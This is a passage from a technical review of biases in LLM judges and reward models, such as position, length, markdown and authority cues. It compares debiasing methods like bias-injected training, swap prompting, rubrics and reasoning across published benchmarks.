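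A direct test of position bias would be particularly useful for FairJudge because its starting model is related to Qwen 3 8B, a text-only model that was the most position-biased judge Norman and colleagues tested. With Qwen 3 8B as the judge, the first answer's share of wins was 19.2 points away from 50%. Training may have removed much of this bias in FairJudge, but higher agreement with people isn't enough to show that. A judge could agree with people more often on easy pairs while still choosing by position on close ones.

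Such a test would take less than three minutes for 1,000 pairs judged in both orders, since FairJudge-8B in fast mode judges 1,000 items in 79 seconds on one RTX 4090 graphics card. *JudgeLM* reported swap consistency in 2023 for the data on which FairJudge builds. Adding swapped examples to a small training set raised JudgeLM-7B's swap consistency from 73.5% to 78.9%, but its agreement with GPT-4 rose by only 0.6 points, so agreement would have been a poor guide to the change in position bias.

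Length bias would need a separate test, because a judge trained to avoid one bias can still have another. JudgeLM-7B was trained with swapped answers but still had a Bias Sensitivity Rate of 31.6% on JudgeBiasBench. FairJudge's verdicts on PandaLM could give a first indication without new runs. If training reduced a preference for long answers, most of the gain should come from pairs in which people preferred the shorter answer. An equal gain on pairs in which people preferred the longer answer would suggest that FairJudge had instead become better at judging quality.

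The claim of adaptivity also lacks a direct test. The benchmark includes different rubrics, but none of the tables shows what happens when the rubric changes and the answers stay the same. A judge that ignored the rubric and scored answers on general quality might still do well on all the tests in the preprint.

### From preprint to conference

Yang and colleagues made more cautious claims in the conference abstract than in their February preprint. In the preprint, they claimed that FairJudge "consistently" improves agreement and F1, reduces non-semantic biases and outperforms much larger models. In the conference abstract, they claimed improvements in "several evaluation settings", a reduction in "selected non-semantic biases", and performance that is "competitive or stronger" compared with larger general-purpose models on judging tasks. The new wording fits the agreement results better,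 since Qwen2.5-72B beats FairJudge on one test. In the new abstract, they don't name the selected biases or give a figure for any of them.

Other researchers can't yet easily fill the gap. The preprint describes the training data and benchmark as publicly released, but elsewhere it promises to release all resources after acceptance. As of early December 2026, there appear to be no public reviews of the paper, released weights for the judge or independent tests.

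## Does training on bias-injected examples make a judge more robust?

The FairJudge results don't show how the trained judge responds to an irrelevant cue. Zhou and colleagues, who built JudgeBiasBench, measured this response in judges they trained on examples with known cues. The training cut the Bias Sensitivity Rate (BSR), the share of correct verdicts that a cue turns wrong, by about half in a judge that writes its verdicts and by about two thirds in reward models, which output only a score. However, the cue almost always favoured the worse answer in the training examples, so the judges may have learned to distrust the cue instead of ignoring it.

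### Making the biased examples

The training pairs come from a dataset of about 65,000 pairs, each with a question, a better answer and a worse one. For cues in an answer's style or the writer's stated identity, GPT-4o writes an extra worse answer, while the question and the better answer stay the same. The extra answer has to look plausible, contain a subtle error and display the chosen cue prominently. For majority opinion, answer order and the "wait, wait, wait" phrase, the researchers change the prompt as in the benchmark.

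GPT-4o then checks every new example and drops those in which the originally better answer is no longer better. Two PhD students examined 100 of the remaining examples and found that the originally better answer was still better in 96, but the cue was clearly present in only 87. Training without GPT-4o's check gave worse results on JudgeBiasBench and on most general benchmarks.

### The two objectives

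A judge that writes out its verdicts starts by learning to imitate GPT-4o's reasoning on 100 examples per bias. It then trains with GRPO, the reinforcement learning method from FairJudge's third stage, which reinforces judgments that get a higher reward than the others in their group. The reward is 1 for the right verdict and 0 for a wrong one, minus 0.5 if the format is wrong. The reward has no term for bias, so any debiasing has to come from the examples.

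A reward model gives each answer $r$ to a question $q$ a score $s(q, r)$. Its contrastive objective, called InfoNCE, compares the better answer $r^+$ with the ordinary worse answer $r^-$ and $n$ biased ones $\tilde{r}_i^-$ at the same time:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\frac{e^{s(q,r^+)/\tau}}{e^{s(q,r^+)/\tau} + e^{s(q,r^-)/\tau} + \sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{s(q,\tilde{r}_i^-)/\tau}}$$

The temperature $\tau$ sets how sharply the loss responds to differences in score. Suppose $\tau = 1$, the better answer scores 2 and an ordinary worse answer scores 0. The loss is then 0.13. Adding a biased answer that scores 1.5 raises it to 0.55, and training pushes the biased answer's score down about four and a half times as hard as the ordinary one's. Training therefore pushes hardest against whichever wrong answer the judge scores highest.

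### Results

The table compares this training with ordinary preference training and with OffsetBias, an older set of training examples. The last column averages four general benchmarks: RewardBench, JudgeBench, RMB and RM-Bench. A written verdict counts on these only if it is right in both orders of the two answers, so the scores in that column aren't comparable between the two types of judge.

| Judge | Training | Accuracy, original pairs | Accuracy, cue added | BSR | General benchmarks |
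|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B, written verdicts | None | 71.7% | 61.4% | 26.9% | 52.6% |
| | Ordinary | 73.1% | 64.9% | 20.7% | 64.3% |
| | OffsetBias | 74.8% | 66.9% | 20.5% | 63.6% |
| | Bias-injected | 72.1% | 77.4% | 10.8% | 62.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, reward model | Ordinary | 77.0% | 56.9% | 33.3% | 72.9% |
| | OffsetBias | 77.4% | 60.9% | 29.6% | 73.5% |
| | Bias-injected | 75.5% | 80.5% | 12.2% | 73.0% |
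| Llama 3.1 8B, reward model | Ordinary | 79.8% | 60.0% | 31.2% | 72.4% |
| | OffsetBias | 78.4% | 63.5% | 27.7% | 71.5% |
| | Bias-injected | 77.2% | 83.7% | 9.3% | 72.4% |

The written-verdict judge's BSR fell by 16 points, and ordinary training accounts for 6 of them. The reward models with ordinary training also used a different loss, but this explains little of their improvement. In a separate comparison, Qwen's BSR was 30.4% when the contrastive objective included no biased answers and 12.2% when it included one biased answer for every ordinary worse answer.

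The bias-trained judges were more robust, but they were 1.0 to 2.6 points less accurate against the human labels on the original pairs than judges with ordinary training. All three also lost 2.6 to 4.0 points on JudgeBench. The reward models made up for these losses elsewhere, mainly on RM-Bench, which includes tests of style bias.

Adding more biased examples lowered the written-verdict judge's scores on the general benchmarks without reducing its BSR. The judge averaged 62.4% with one biased pair for every four ordinary ones, and 58.2% with equal numbers. As the share of biased pairs rose, BSR went from 10.8% to 15.1% and back to 11.1%, so differences of a few points between training runs probably mean little. Larger models had a lower BSR when they wrote verdicts, while reward models from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters had similar rates.

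Zhou and colleagues report the BSR for each bias before this training but only the average after it, so their results don't show whether the judge improved on all twelve biases or improved a great deal on a few. Before training, the Qwen judge's BSR ranged from 12.3% for tone to 42.2% for attractive formatting, with length at 36.2%.

### Ignoring the cue or voting against it?

After training, all three judges were more accurate when the cue was present than when it was absent. A judge that ignored the cue should be about equally accurate in both cases. Adding the cue corrected 47% of the written-verdict judge's wrong verdicts, compared with 26% after ordinary training. For the reward models, it corrected about 60%, compared with about 25%. A judge that treats a citation or a bold heading as a sign of a bad answer would produce this pattern.

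A more innocent explanation is that padding or flattery may have made the worse answer genuinely worse, since Gemini rewrote both answers to make the test pairs. Putting the cues on the better answers would settle this, and two of the twelve tests, gender and race, already do so. In both, the identity statement appears on the worse answer in training but on the better one in the test, so a judge that had learned to reject every answer with such a statement would fail. These items make up a fifth of the reward models' test, so the Llama model, with an overall BSR of 9.3%, cannot have learned to reject them all. Its BSR on these items could still be as high as about 45%, if it was equally accurate on all items beforehand.

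Training and testing overlap in other ways too. Zhou and colleagues used the same twelve biases in both, with identical changes for majority opinion, order and the "wait" phrase. The questions differ, and so do the style cues, which GPT-4o wrote for training and Gemini wrote for the test. The results therefore support transfer to new questions and, for style, to cues written by another model, but they provide no evidence about biases outside these twelve. Training on eleven biases and testing on the twelfth, for each in turn, would test transfer to a new bias.

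### Making the cue useless

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested both transfer and the danger of one-sided examples in *Making Bias Non-Predictive*. They trained Qwen3-4B on two-option exam questions that included a claim that most people choose a particular option. The claim was right half the time, so neither following nor opposing it could improve accuracy.

A correct answer earns 1 point, and a readable format earns a small bonus. If the majority is wrong, the model earns an extra $\gamma_1$ for resisting it and loses $\gamma_1$ for following it. If the majority is right, the model loses $\gamma_2$ for opposing it but gains nothing extra for agreeing. The researchers argue that the best policy is to ignore the majority, which is true when the model knows the answer. When it is guessing, always opposing the majority earns $\gamma_1 - \gamma_2/2$ more per question than always following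 it, so the two strategies earn the same only if $\gamma_2$ is twice $\gamma_1$.

They also trained a version on examples in which the majority was always wrong, as in Zhou and colleagues' examples. This version kept its verdict more often when the majority was wrong (84.2% of cases, up from 63.6%), but less often when the majority was right (71.2%, down from 90.4%). The balanced version kept its verdict in 80.0% and 89.7% of these cases, respectively. One-sided examples can therefore teach a judge to oppose a cue, at least in a small model with a single cue.

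The table shows the balanced version's accuracy on subjects and cues it did not see in training, apart from majority opinion. Without any cue, accuracy rose from 77.0% to 84.4%.

| Cue | Before: favours right answer | Before: favours wrong answer | After: favours right answer | After: favours wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority opinion | 83.8% | 70.1% | 91.9% | 83.3% |
| Authority | 82.5% | 73.1% | 87.9% | 75.6% |
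| Distracting information | 78.8% | 45.9% | 77.5% | 85.0% |
| Position (first place) | 93.2% | 47.7% | 90.4% | 40.9% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that resistance carries over to authority and distraction bias but not to position bias. The distraction result is striking, though the model now does slightly better when the distraction favours the wrong answer. The evidence on authority bias is weaker. The model is more accurate overall, but the gap between the two conditions grew from 9.4 to 12.3 points, so its accuracy depends on authority at least as much as before. The researchers tested the method on exam questions with known answers, not on open-ended judging.

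Order bias needs its own training. *J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows the judge each pair in both orders and gives it a reward of 1 only if it is right both times. A judge that is consistently wrong earns nothing, whereas a reward for agreement between the two verdicts would reward it. On questions with checkable answers, Llama 3.1 8B changed its verdict with the order on 44.1% of pairs before training. Training on both orders with an ordinary reward reduced this to 36.8%, and the joint reward reduced it to 28.7%. Average accuracy was 58.8% with the ordinary reward and 58.3% with the joint reward, so the extra consistency did not make verdicts more accurate on average.

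A pointwise version scores each answer separately, so their order can't affect it. It ranked 53.8% of pairs correctly and gave both answers the same score on 9.4%, while the judge trained with the joint reward was right in both orders on 43.9%. Whitehouse and colleagues also measured how often the 70-billion-parameter pairwise judge agreed with human votes from Chatbot Arena. Agreement rose by only 0.4 points, compared with a gain of 7.2 points on checkable questions.

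### Earlier training data

Before researchers injected named biases, they trained judges on wrong answers that looked good. *Mitigating the Bias of Large Language Model Evaluation* (2024), an earlier paper from Zhou's group, used polished answers to a similar but different question. In *OffsetBias*, Park, Jwa and colleagues (2024) combined such answers with ones containing deliberate errors or omissions. They had first asked GPT-4 for wrong answers with a particular bias, but it struggled to make them difficult enough. Asking for a type of error worked better. They discarded about 60% of the examples for being too easy or not wrong, which left 8,504 pairs.

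Adding the OffsetBias pairs to ordinary training data improved the judge in every category of the three benchmarks tested. In a later test by Zhou and colleagues, OffsetBias lowered BSR by no more than 3.7 points. That comparison may be unfair to OffsetBias because its judges were trained with supervised fine-tuning or a different loss, so both the training method and the data differed.

### Why were older fine-tuned judges more biased?

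Fine-tuned judges such as JudgeLM and Prometheus were more easily misled than general-purpose models, which is puzzling if training can reduce bias. Huang, Qu and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation*, found the same on LLMBar's four adversarial sets, where the worse answer is more polished. JudgeLM-7B was right on 23% to 47% of pairs, below chance, while GPT-4 was right on 64% to 77%.

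Their main explanation is that fine-tuning had turned the judges into narrow classifiers. A classifier built on DeBERTa, a small older model that doesn't generate text, scored 81.3% on JudgeLM's test, almost the same as JudgeLM-7B's 82.4%. When asked to explain their reasoning before deciding, judges kept to their old output format. The judges seem to have learned patterns that predict the labels in one dataset, and these patterns failed when a polished answer was wrong.

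Huang and colleagues also suggest that a model trained to write fluent, wordy text comes to prefer such text when it judges. DeBERTa did do better than JudgeLM on the adversarial sets, averaging 40% against 31%. But 40% is still below chance, so a preference for fluent text can't be the whole explanation.

Preference labels can teach a bias. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) point out in *RRM* that if the longer answer wins in 80% of pairs, a reward model can reach 80% accuracy just by picking the longer answer.

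However, fine-tuning does not have to add bias. Park and colleagues first trained Llama 3 8B on 268,000 ordinary preference examples, before adding any examples of their own, and its average on the same adversarial sets rose from 44.8% to 63.7%. Zhou and colleagues' Qwen judge also became less sensitive to cues after ordinary training. The older judges started from weaker models and often learned from GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 labels on weak answers, which may matter more than fine-tuning itself. The gap between specialised and general judges also seems smaller by 2026. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, cues changed 11.5 verdicts per 100 beyond chance for the median typed decision model, a specialised alternative to an LLM judge, and 9.7 for the median LLM judge.

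### Does the gain survive in training?

A reward model's remaining biases matter most when another model trains on its scores, because that model can learn to exploit them. Liu and colleagues tested a debiased reward model in this setting. Their method adds training pairs that include answers taken from other questions. In these pairs, an on-topic answer is labeled better than an off-topic one, regardless of formatting, and two off-topic answers are labeled a tie. Long answers and bold type therefore appear among both losing and winning answers, and the method doesn't require a list of biases in advance. The original human preferences stay in the data, so the method weakens the link between these features and winning but may not remove it.

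The new data raised a 9-billion-parameter Gemma reward model's accuracy on RewardBench from 80.6% to 84.2%. The researchers then trained one chatbot with the original reward model and another with the debiased one. The chatbot trained with the debiased model scored 8.31 on MT-Bench, compared with 7.27 for the other, and its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval was 52.5%, compared with 33.5%. The benefit therefore carried over to chatbot training, and longer answers alone don't explain it. But LLM judges produce both of these scores, so a chatbot could still have gained from a style that both its reward model and the judges score highly.

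Two later studies, *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) and *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025), also report that more robust reward models produced better chatbots. Zhou and colleagues tested their judges only on benchmarks. Training a chatbot with those judges as reward models would also be a good test of over-correction, since a judge that penalises citations or headings should produce a chatbot that avoids them even when they help the reader.

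## Does the same correction work for every judge model and task?

Most people who use LLM judges can't retrain them, so they correct for bias by changing the prompt or asking for a verdict more than once. They can do this with any model, but a correction that helps one judge on one task may do nothing for another judge or do harm on another task.

In the broadest comparison, *Judging the Judges*, Soumik tested five judges between April and June 2025: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B. Each judge compared 400 pairs from MT-Bench with human labels and 200 pairs from LLMBar in which the worse answer has some superficial appeal. Soumik used another 375 controlled pairs to measure bias. The judges could always call a tie.

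Soumik tried nine strategies, counting a plain prompt as the baseline. The main results cover four corrections:

- **Swap:** The judge sees the pair in both orders. If the two verdicts disagree, the result is a tie.
- **Rubric:** The judge scores each answer from 1 to 5 on accuracy, relevance, completeness, clarity and depth of reasoning, then gives a verdict. The scores don't determine the verdict.
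- **Chain of thought:** The judge analyses the answers step by step before deciding.
- **Combined:** One prompt asks for both the analysis and the rubric scores, and the judge answers it in both orders, with the same rule for ties.

The others include a vote among three runs of one model, a vote across model families and a prompt with a reference answer.

### Five judges with different biases

In most of the controlled pairs, the two answers have the same content, so the right verdict is a tie. The bias score is the share of verdicts for the answer with a given feature minus the share for the other answer. A judge that picks the markdown answer 80% of the time, picks the plain prose answer 12% of the time and calls a tie 8% of the time scores +0.68.

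| Judge | Markdown over plain prose | Longer over shorter |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.44 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 |

A length penalty that suited Llama would be wrong for Claude. But the length scores come from only 50 pairs, so the two small negative scores could be due to chance.

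Position bias was at most 0.04 for every judge, but this test may be too easy because it shows the judge two identical answers, and a judge that notices can call a tie. On real MT-Bench pairs, Norman and colleagues found that the first answer's share of wins with Gemini 2.5 Flash was 12.5 percentage points away from 50%, which would be about 0.25 on Soumik's scale. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* also used pairs of different answers, and found that swapping the answers' order changed 21 more of GPT-4o's verdicts per 100 than repeating the same prompt did.

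A preference for markdown is a bias only if readers don't share it. To check whether they do, Soumik and a volunteer each chose the answer they would rather read in 30 of the style pairs, without knowing which version would come first. They chose markdown 57% of the time (63% and 50%) and agreed on only 53% of pairs. On the same pairs, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose markdown 97% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Flash 90%, Claude 83%, Llama 73% and GPT-4o 53%. Llama's figure looks moderate only because it called many pairs ties, and it chose plain prose just once.

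There were only two annotators, and one of them designed the study. The judges' rates may also be slightly inflated, because Markdown always came first in the original version of these pairs, and every judge except Claude preferred it more strongly in that order than on average over both orders. Still, the two Gemini judges are so far above 57% that neither problem is likely to explain the gap.

Style bias also depends on the topic. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude chose markdown every time for mathematics, but in creative writing Claude had no preference and GPT-4o favoured plain prose (−0.45). These figures come from ten questions per topic. Headings and lists may make a technical answer easier to read, so part of the preference for markdown could be justified. A correction strong enough for Claude's verdicts on mathematics would over-correct its verdicts on creative writing.

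### Gains depend on the judge

The table shows agreement with the human labels on MT-Bench. A verdict counts as correct only if it matches the label exactly, including ties.

| Judge | Plain prompt | Swap | Rubric | Chain of thought | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0% | 58.8% | 60.0% | 65.2% | 69.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5% | 68.2% | 65.5% | 65.5% | 71.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0% | 68.0% | 67.2% | 66.0% | 69.5% |
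| GPT-4o | 65.0% | 66.5% | 64.0% | 65.4% | 65.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 66.7% | 66.0% | 66.2% | 65.5% |

The combined strategy raised Claude's agreement by 11.5 points but barely changed GPT-4o's or Gemini 2.5 Pro's. It changed many of GPT-4o's verdicts, but 42 went from wrong to right and 39 from right to wrong.

Claude's large gain may have more to do with ties than with bias. With the plain prompt, it called 98 ties, while the other judges called 12 to 17. People called 97, but Claude's low agreement with them suggests that its ties were often on different pairs. With chain of thought, Claude called only 14 ties, and its agreement rose to about the level the other judges had reached without any correction. Norman and colleagues left out the pairs that people called ties and found that Claude Sonnet 4 agreed with people on 84.3% of the rest, slightly more than GPT-4o or Gemini 2.5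 Pro did. Claude's low starting point in Soumik's test therefore seems to come from how it responded to the plain prompt.

### Which gains are statistically significant?

The combined strategy corrected 69 of Claude's wrong verdicts and made 23 correct ones wrong, a difference far too large to be due to chance by McNemar's test. With 400 pairs, the test can reliably detect a gain of about 4 to 5 points, or 16 to 20 verdicts. It could miss a smaller gain, so the results for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro don't prove that the corrections have no effect on those models.

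Testing four corrections on five judges gives 20 comparisons, and one would be expected to pass the usual 5% threshold by luck. The Holm-Bonferroni method guards against this by ranking the $p$-values and requiring the smallest to be below 0.05/20, the next below 0.05/19, and so on until one fails.

The paper says in some places that three gains survive and in others that two do. Both numbers follow from its tables, but from different tests. The main analysis is a regression that accounts for the same pairs appearing under every strategy. Its three smallest $p$-values are below 0.0001 for the combined strategy with Claude and with Gemini 2.5 Flash, and 0.0009 for chain of thought with Claude. All three pass, since the third threshold is 0.05/18 ≈ 0.0028. McNemar's test gives 0.004 for chain of thought with Claude, which is above that threshold, so only two gains survive.

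An appendix passage corrects for seven tests instead of 20 and gives $p = 0.012$ for swapping with Gemini 2.5 Pro, while the table gives 0.735. The passage was probably left over from an earlier draft. After correction, the combined strategy's gains for Claude and Gemini 2.5 Flash are significant in both main tests, but Llama's 4.5-point gain is not significant in either.

Soumik's headline result is that Gemini 2.5 Flash with the combined strategy beats the more expensive judges, but it is safer to conclude that it agreed with people about as often as Claude at about a fifteenth of the cost. Gemini reached 71.0% agreement at about $0.001 per verdict, compared with 69.5% at $0.015 for Claude. That lead is only six pairs, and the highest of 25 results is probably slightly inflated by chance.

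### Gains depend on the task

The results on LLMBar are quite different:

| Judge | Plain prompt | Swap | Rubric | Chain of thought | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74.0% | 70.0% | 74.0% | 87.0% | 78.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 80.0% | 78.5% | 82.0% | 83.0% | 81.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.5% | 60.0% | 58.5% | 70.5% | 53.5% |
| GPT-4o | 73.4% | 62.3% | 71.9% | 76.4% | 65.3% |
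| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.5% | 76.0% | 84.0% | 83.5% | 76.5% |

The combined strategy had raised Llama's agreement from 65.0% to 69.5% on MT-Bench. On LLMBar it cut agreement from 66.5% to 53.5%.

Ties explain much of the reversal. The swap rule can only keep the judge's first verdict or replace it with a tie. On LLMBar, one answer is always better, so a tie is always wrong. Apart from random variation between runs, swapping can only remove correct verdicts there, and GPT-4o lost about 22. On MT-Bench, people called 24% of pairs a tie, so a new tie may be right.

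The rule therefore helps only if ties are common among the pairs on which the judge contradicts itself. Suppose people call a tie on a share $t$ of those pairs, and the judge's first verdict on the rest is no better than a coin flip. Keeping the first verdict is right with probability $(1-t)/2$ and calling a tie is right with probability $t$, so calling a tie is more accurate when $t$ is above one third. If the judge does better than a coin flip, $t$ has to be higher still.

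The share of verdicts the rule overturns also varies with the task. In the tests by Norman and colleagues, swapping the answers changed 7.7% of Llama 3.3 70B's verdicts on MT-Bench and 25.3% on JudgeBench, where one answer is objectively correct. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro changed their verdicts less often on JudgeBench than on MT-Bench. Swapping would therefore reduce Llama's accuracy most on JudgeBench, where a tie is never right, but would have little effect on the stronger judges' accuracy.

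A high tie rate doesn't measure position bias either, because a judge can call ties before the order is swapped. Claude Sonnet 4 did so on a quarter of pairs in Soumik's test. *WARP* (2026), which compares generated texts about public opinion, reports 46% ties for the same model and treats that rate as a measure of position bias.

The rubric alone lowered Llama's agreement on LLMBar by 8 points with a single call per pair, so ties don't explain every drop in agreement there. Chain of thought was the only correction that did not lower agreement in any of the ten combinations of judge and benchmark, and Soumik recommends it as the default for an untested judge. But only Claude's gains from it were statistically significant.

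Warnings about bias can also help on one task and hurt on another. In *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Lou and colleagues (2025) told judges that most people favoured a wrong answer, then added a prompt telling them to make up their own minds, check authorities' claims, and ignore answer order and irrelevant details. They tested this on pairs of answers with preference labels and on ten-option chemistry questions.

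| Judge | Preference pairs | Chemistry questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 61% → 72% | 43% → 39% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 40% → 66% | 43% → 31% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 43% → 72% | 47% → 50% |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 42% → 54% | 36% → 31% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 50% → 68% | 81% → 89% |

The prompt improved accuracy for all five judges on the preference pairs, but reduced it for three of them in chemistry. A general instruction to check reasoning for bias raised average accuracy on the preference pairs by 10 points, compared with 19 for the prompt, but it didn't lower any judge's accuracy on either task.

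Five worked examples of unbiased judging raised scores on the preference pairs the most, by an average of 27 points. With these examples, all five judges scored higher with the misleading majority than they originally had without it. The judges may have learned to vote against the majority, as in other tests where the cue always marks the wrong answer.

### Higher agreement with no less bias

Claude's results show why agreement with people can't stand in for a bias test:

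| Claude Sonnet 4 | Agreement, MT-Bench | Style bias | Length bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 58.0% | +0.68 | −0.12 |
| Chain of thought | 65.2% | +0.49 | +0.06 |
| Combined | 69.5% | +0.73 | +0.14 |

The combined strategy gave the highest agreement but did not reduce Claude's bias toward markdown. Chain of thought alone reduced style bias in Claude and in Gemini 2.5 Pro (from 0.76 to 0.60). The combined prompt also includes step-by-step analysis, so adding the rubric, the second order or both seems to have cancelled that reduction in Claude.

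Length bias followed a similar pattern. Under the combined strategy, the preference for longer answers increased in four of the five judges, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had the highest agreement. GPT-4o went from −0.04 to +0.28. Individual changes are uncertain with 50 pairs, but there is no sign that the strategy generally reduced this bias. This may be because a prompt that asks about completeness and depth makes the judge look for detail, and the longer answer appears to have more of it.

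### Does reasoning make a judge more robust?

Many recent models can reason at length before they answer, and users can often switch this on or off. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) compares the two modes in small Qwen3 models on RewardBench, with each model judging every pair of answers in both orders. The table shows accuracy for the 4-billion-parameter model.

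| Set-up | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Mathematics and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 95.1% | 60.1% | 84.2% | 77.1% |
| Rubric | 93.2% | 68.9% | 95.3% | 78.5% |
| Reference answer from Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 95.1% | 70.3% | 90.0% | 85.7% |
| Reasoning switched on | 96.1% | 78.8% | 87.7% | 96.1% |

Reasoning raised average accuracy by 10.5 points and took 1.5 to 2.5 times as much computation. Adding seven worked examples to the prompt gave less than half that gain and took seven to nine times the original computation. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, stayed below 50% on hard chat and safety even with reasoning, so a judge needs some basic ability before reasoning can help.

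The judge was also harder to sway with reasoning. Swap consistency rose from 83.4% to 91.3%, and the share of verdicts that survived a claim about majority opinion rose from 86.6% to 91.8%. Some of this improvement probably reflects general stability, because an irrelevant sentence about one assistant's volunteer work at an animal shelter changed 10.8% of verdicts without reasoning and 6.2% with it. The majority claim changed only two to three percentage points more verdicts than that sentence did, with or without reasoning. Padding remained a serious problem on hard chat, where it changed 41% of verdicts without reasoning and 28% with it.

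Wang and colleagues concluded that reasoning models are no more robust than others to majority opinion on preference data. Their figures are slightly more favorable to reasoning, though the choice of model mattered more than whether it reasoned. On four sets of preference pairs, a claimed majority opinion lowered DeepSeek-R1's accuracy by an average of 21 points and that of its non-reasoning relative, DeepSeek-V3, by 33. GPT-4o, which also doesn't reason before answering, lost only 7.

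Whether reasoning is worth the extra computation depends on the task. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Is Not Free*, tested Qwen3 models on three benchmarks and found the largest gains in mathematics and coding, where a judge has to check intermediate steps. On safety and factual knowledge, the gains were small, and accuracy sometimes fell because the judge's reasoning included irrelevant considerations.

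They propose an adaptive method that decides for each item whether the judge should reason. A router $\pi$ learns to maximize accuracy within an average budget $C$:

$$\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\tilde\rho}\ \mathbb{E}_{\tilde\rho}[\text{correct}] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \max_{\tilde\rho}\ \mathbb{E}_{\tilde\rho}[\text{cost}] \le C$$

Here $\tilde\rho$ can be any mix of items close enough to the training data, so training prepares the router for the worst plausible change in the questions it receives. In practice, each item gets a weight proportional to $\exp((\bar r - r_i)/\tau)$, where $r_i$ is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one, and $\bar r$ is the average. With $\tau = 0.5$, a wrong verdict counts about 7.4 times as much as a right one. Zhang and colleagues report a better balance of accuracy and cost than with other routers when the questions change. However, the router learns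 where reasoning makes verdicts correct, not where it reduces bias.

Chain-of-thought reasoning can make pointwise judging worse. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) used the expected value of a judge's scores, as TrustJudge does, and found that judges did better without chain of thought in 30 of 40 comparisons. Once a judge has written out one line of reasoning, it puts nearly all the probability on one score, so the expected value adds little information. In pairwise judging, chain of thought usually helped. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) likewise found that most judges became less consistent when told to give a verdict with no explanation.

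More reasoning doesn't necessarily reduce bias. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) tested seven models for general cognitive biases, though not on judging tasks. It found that anchoring, the pull of an irrelevant starting number, was as strong with the most reasoning as with none, but that a short change to the prompt reduced it.

### When do rubrics help?

Rubrics did little for most of Soumik's judges but raised safety accuracy by 11 points in the study by Jayarao and colleagues. The rubrics' specificity may explain the difference. Soumik used the same five general criteria for every question, while Jayarao and colleagues wrote a separate rubric for each part of RewardBench. Their safety rubrics define a proper refusal, penalize hedging and cover needless refusals of harmless requests, a policy that a judge can't work out just by thinking longer.

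The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) cites evidence that detailed rubrics help with reasoning tasks but hurt with coding tasks when they introduce irrelevant criteria. According to *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), earlier work on essays and instruction-following found that examples, added context and a separate call for each criterion tend to help, while complexity hurts. In the paper's own experiment, after rubrics were clarified without using human labels, the judges agreed more often with one another but not more often with people.

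A rubric can also introduce its own bias. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, reordering the rubric's options was enough to change which answer ranked first for 15% to 41% of prompts. Someone who adds a rubric to reduce style bias would therefore also have to vary the order of its options.

### Newer judges may need the opposite correction

The judge models Soumik tested are now well over a year old. In October 2026, *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* repeated the CALM tests with two Claude models (Haiku 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5), Qwen3.8-27B, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-6.1 Sol. Swapping the order of the answers changed at most 6 more verdicts per 100 than repeating the same prompt did, compared with 37 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, so there is now less position bias for judging in both orders to correct.

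Length bias has changed direction. GPT-3.5 Turbo favored padded answers, but all five newer judges penalized them, even though they were instructed to ignore length. CALM originally padded only the worse answer, so a judge biased against padding looked robust. Padding the better answer revealed the bias. Padding may make an answer worse, so some of the preference for unpadded answers could be justified. But a warning against long answers, or a length penalty fitted to older judges, would strengthen the newer judges' bias against length.

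The newer judges reacted to tone and fake citations as strongly as the old ones, and the direction of the effect again varies. *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* tested six judges and found that when adding an invented citation changed a verdict, the verdict moved away from the cited answer 89% of the time. Yet Yin and colleagues found that fake citations drew judges towards false answers, and that warning judges about such citations helped.

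The type of question may explain the difference. When Wang and colleagues attributed wrong answers to an authority, average accuracy fell by 11 to 17 points on four sets of factual questions but changed by −1 to +8 points on four sets of preference pairs. A judge that can't answer a chemistry question may rely on the expert, but when comparing two chatbot replies it may treat an invented reference as suspicious. A warning to distrust citations would help on the factual questions but could over-correct on the preference pairs.

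### Other languages and expert fields

Reasoning also improves judging in other languages. Jayarao and colleagues tested their 4-billion-parameter judge on RewardBench questions translated into 23 languages, and its average accuracy rose from 75.6% to 84.5% with reasoning. Accuracy improved in every language, with gains ranging from 5 points in Simplified Chinese to 13 in Persian. The test measured accuracy and not responses to irrelevant cues, so it doesn't show that reasoning reduces bias outside English. Norman and colleagues' large comparison used only English text, and they caution against applying its findings to other languages.

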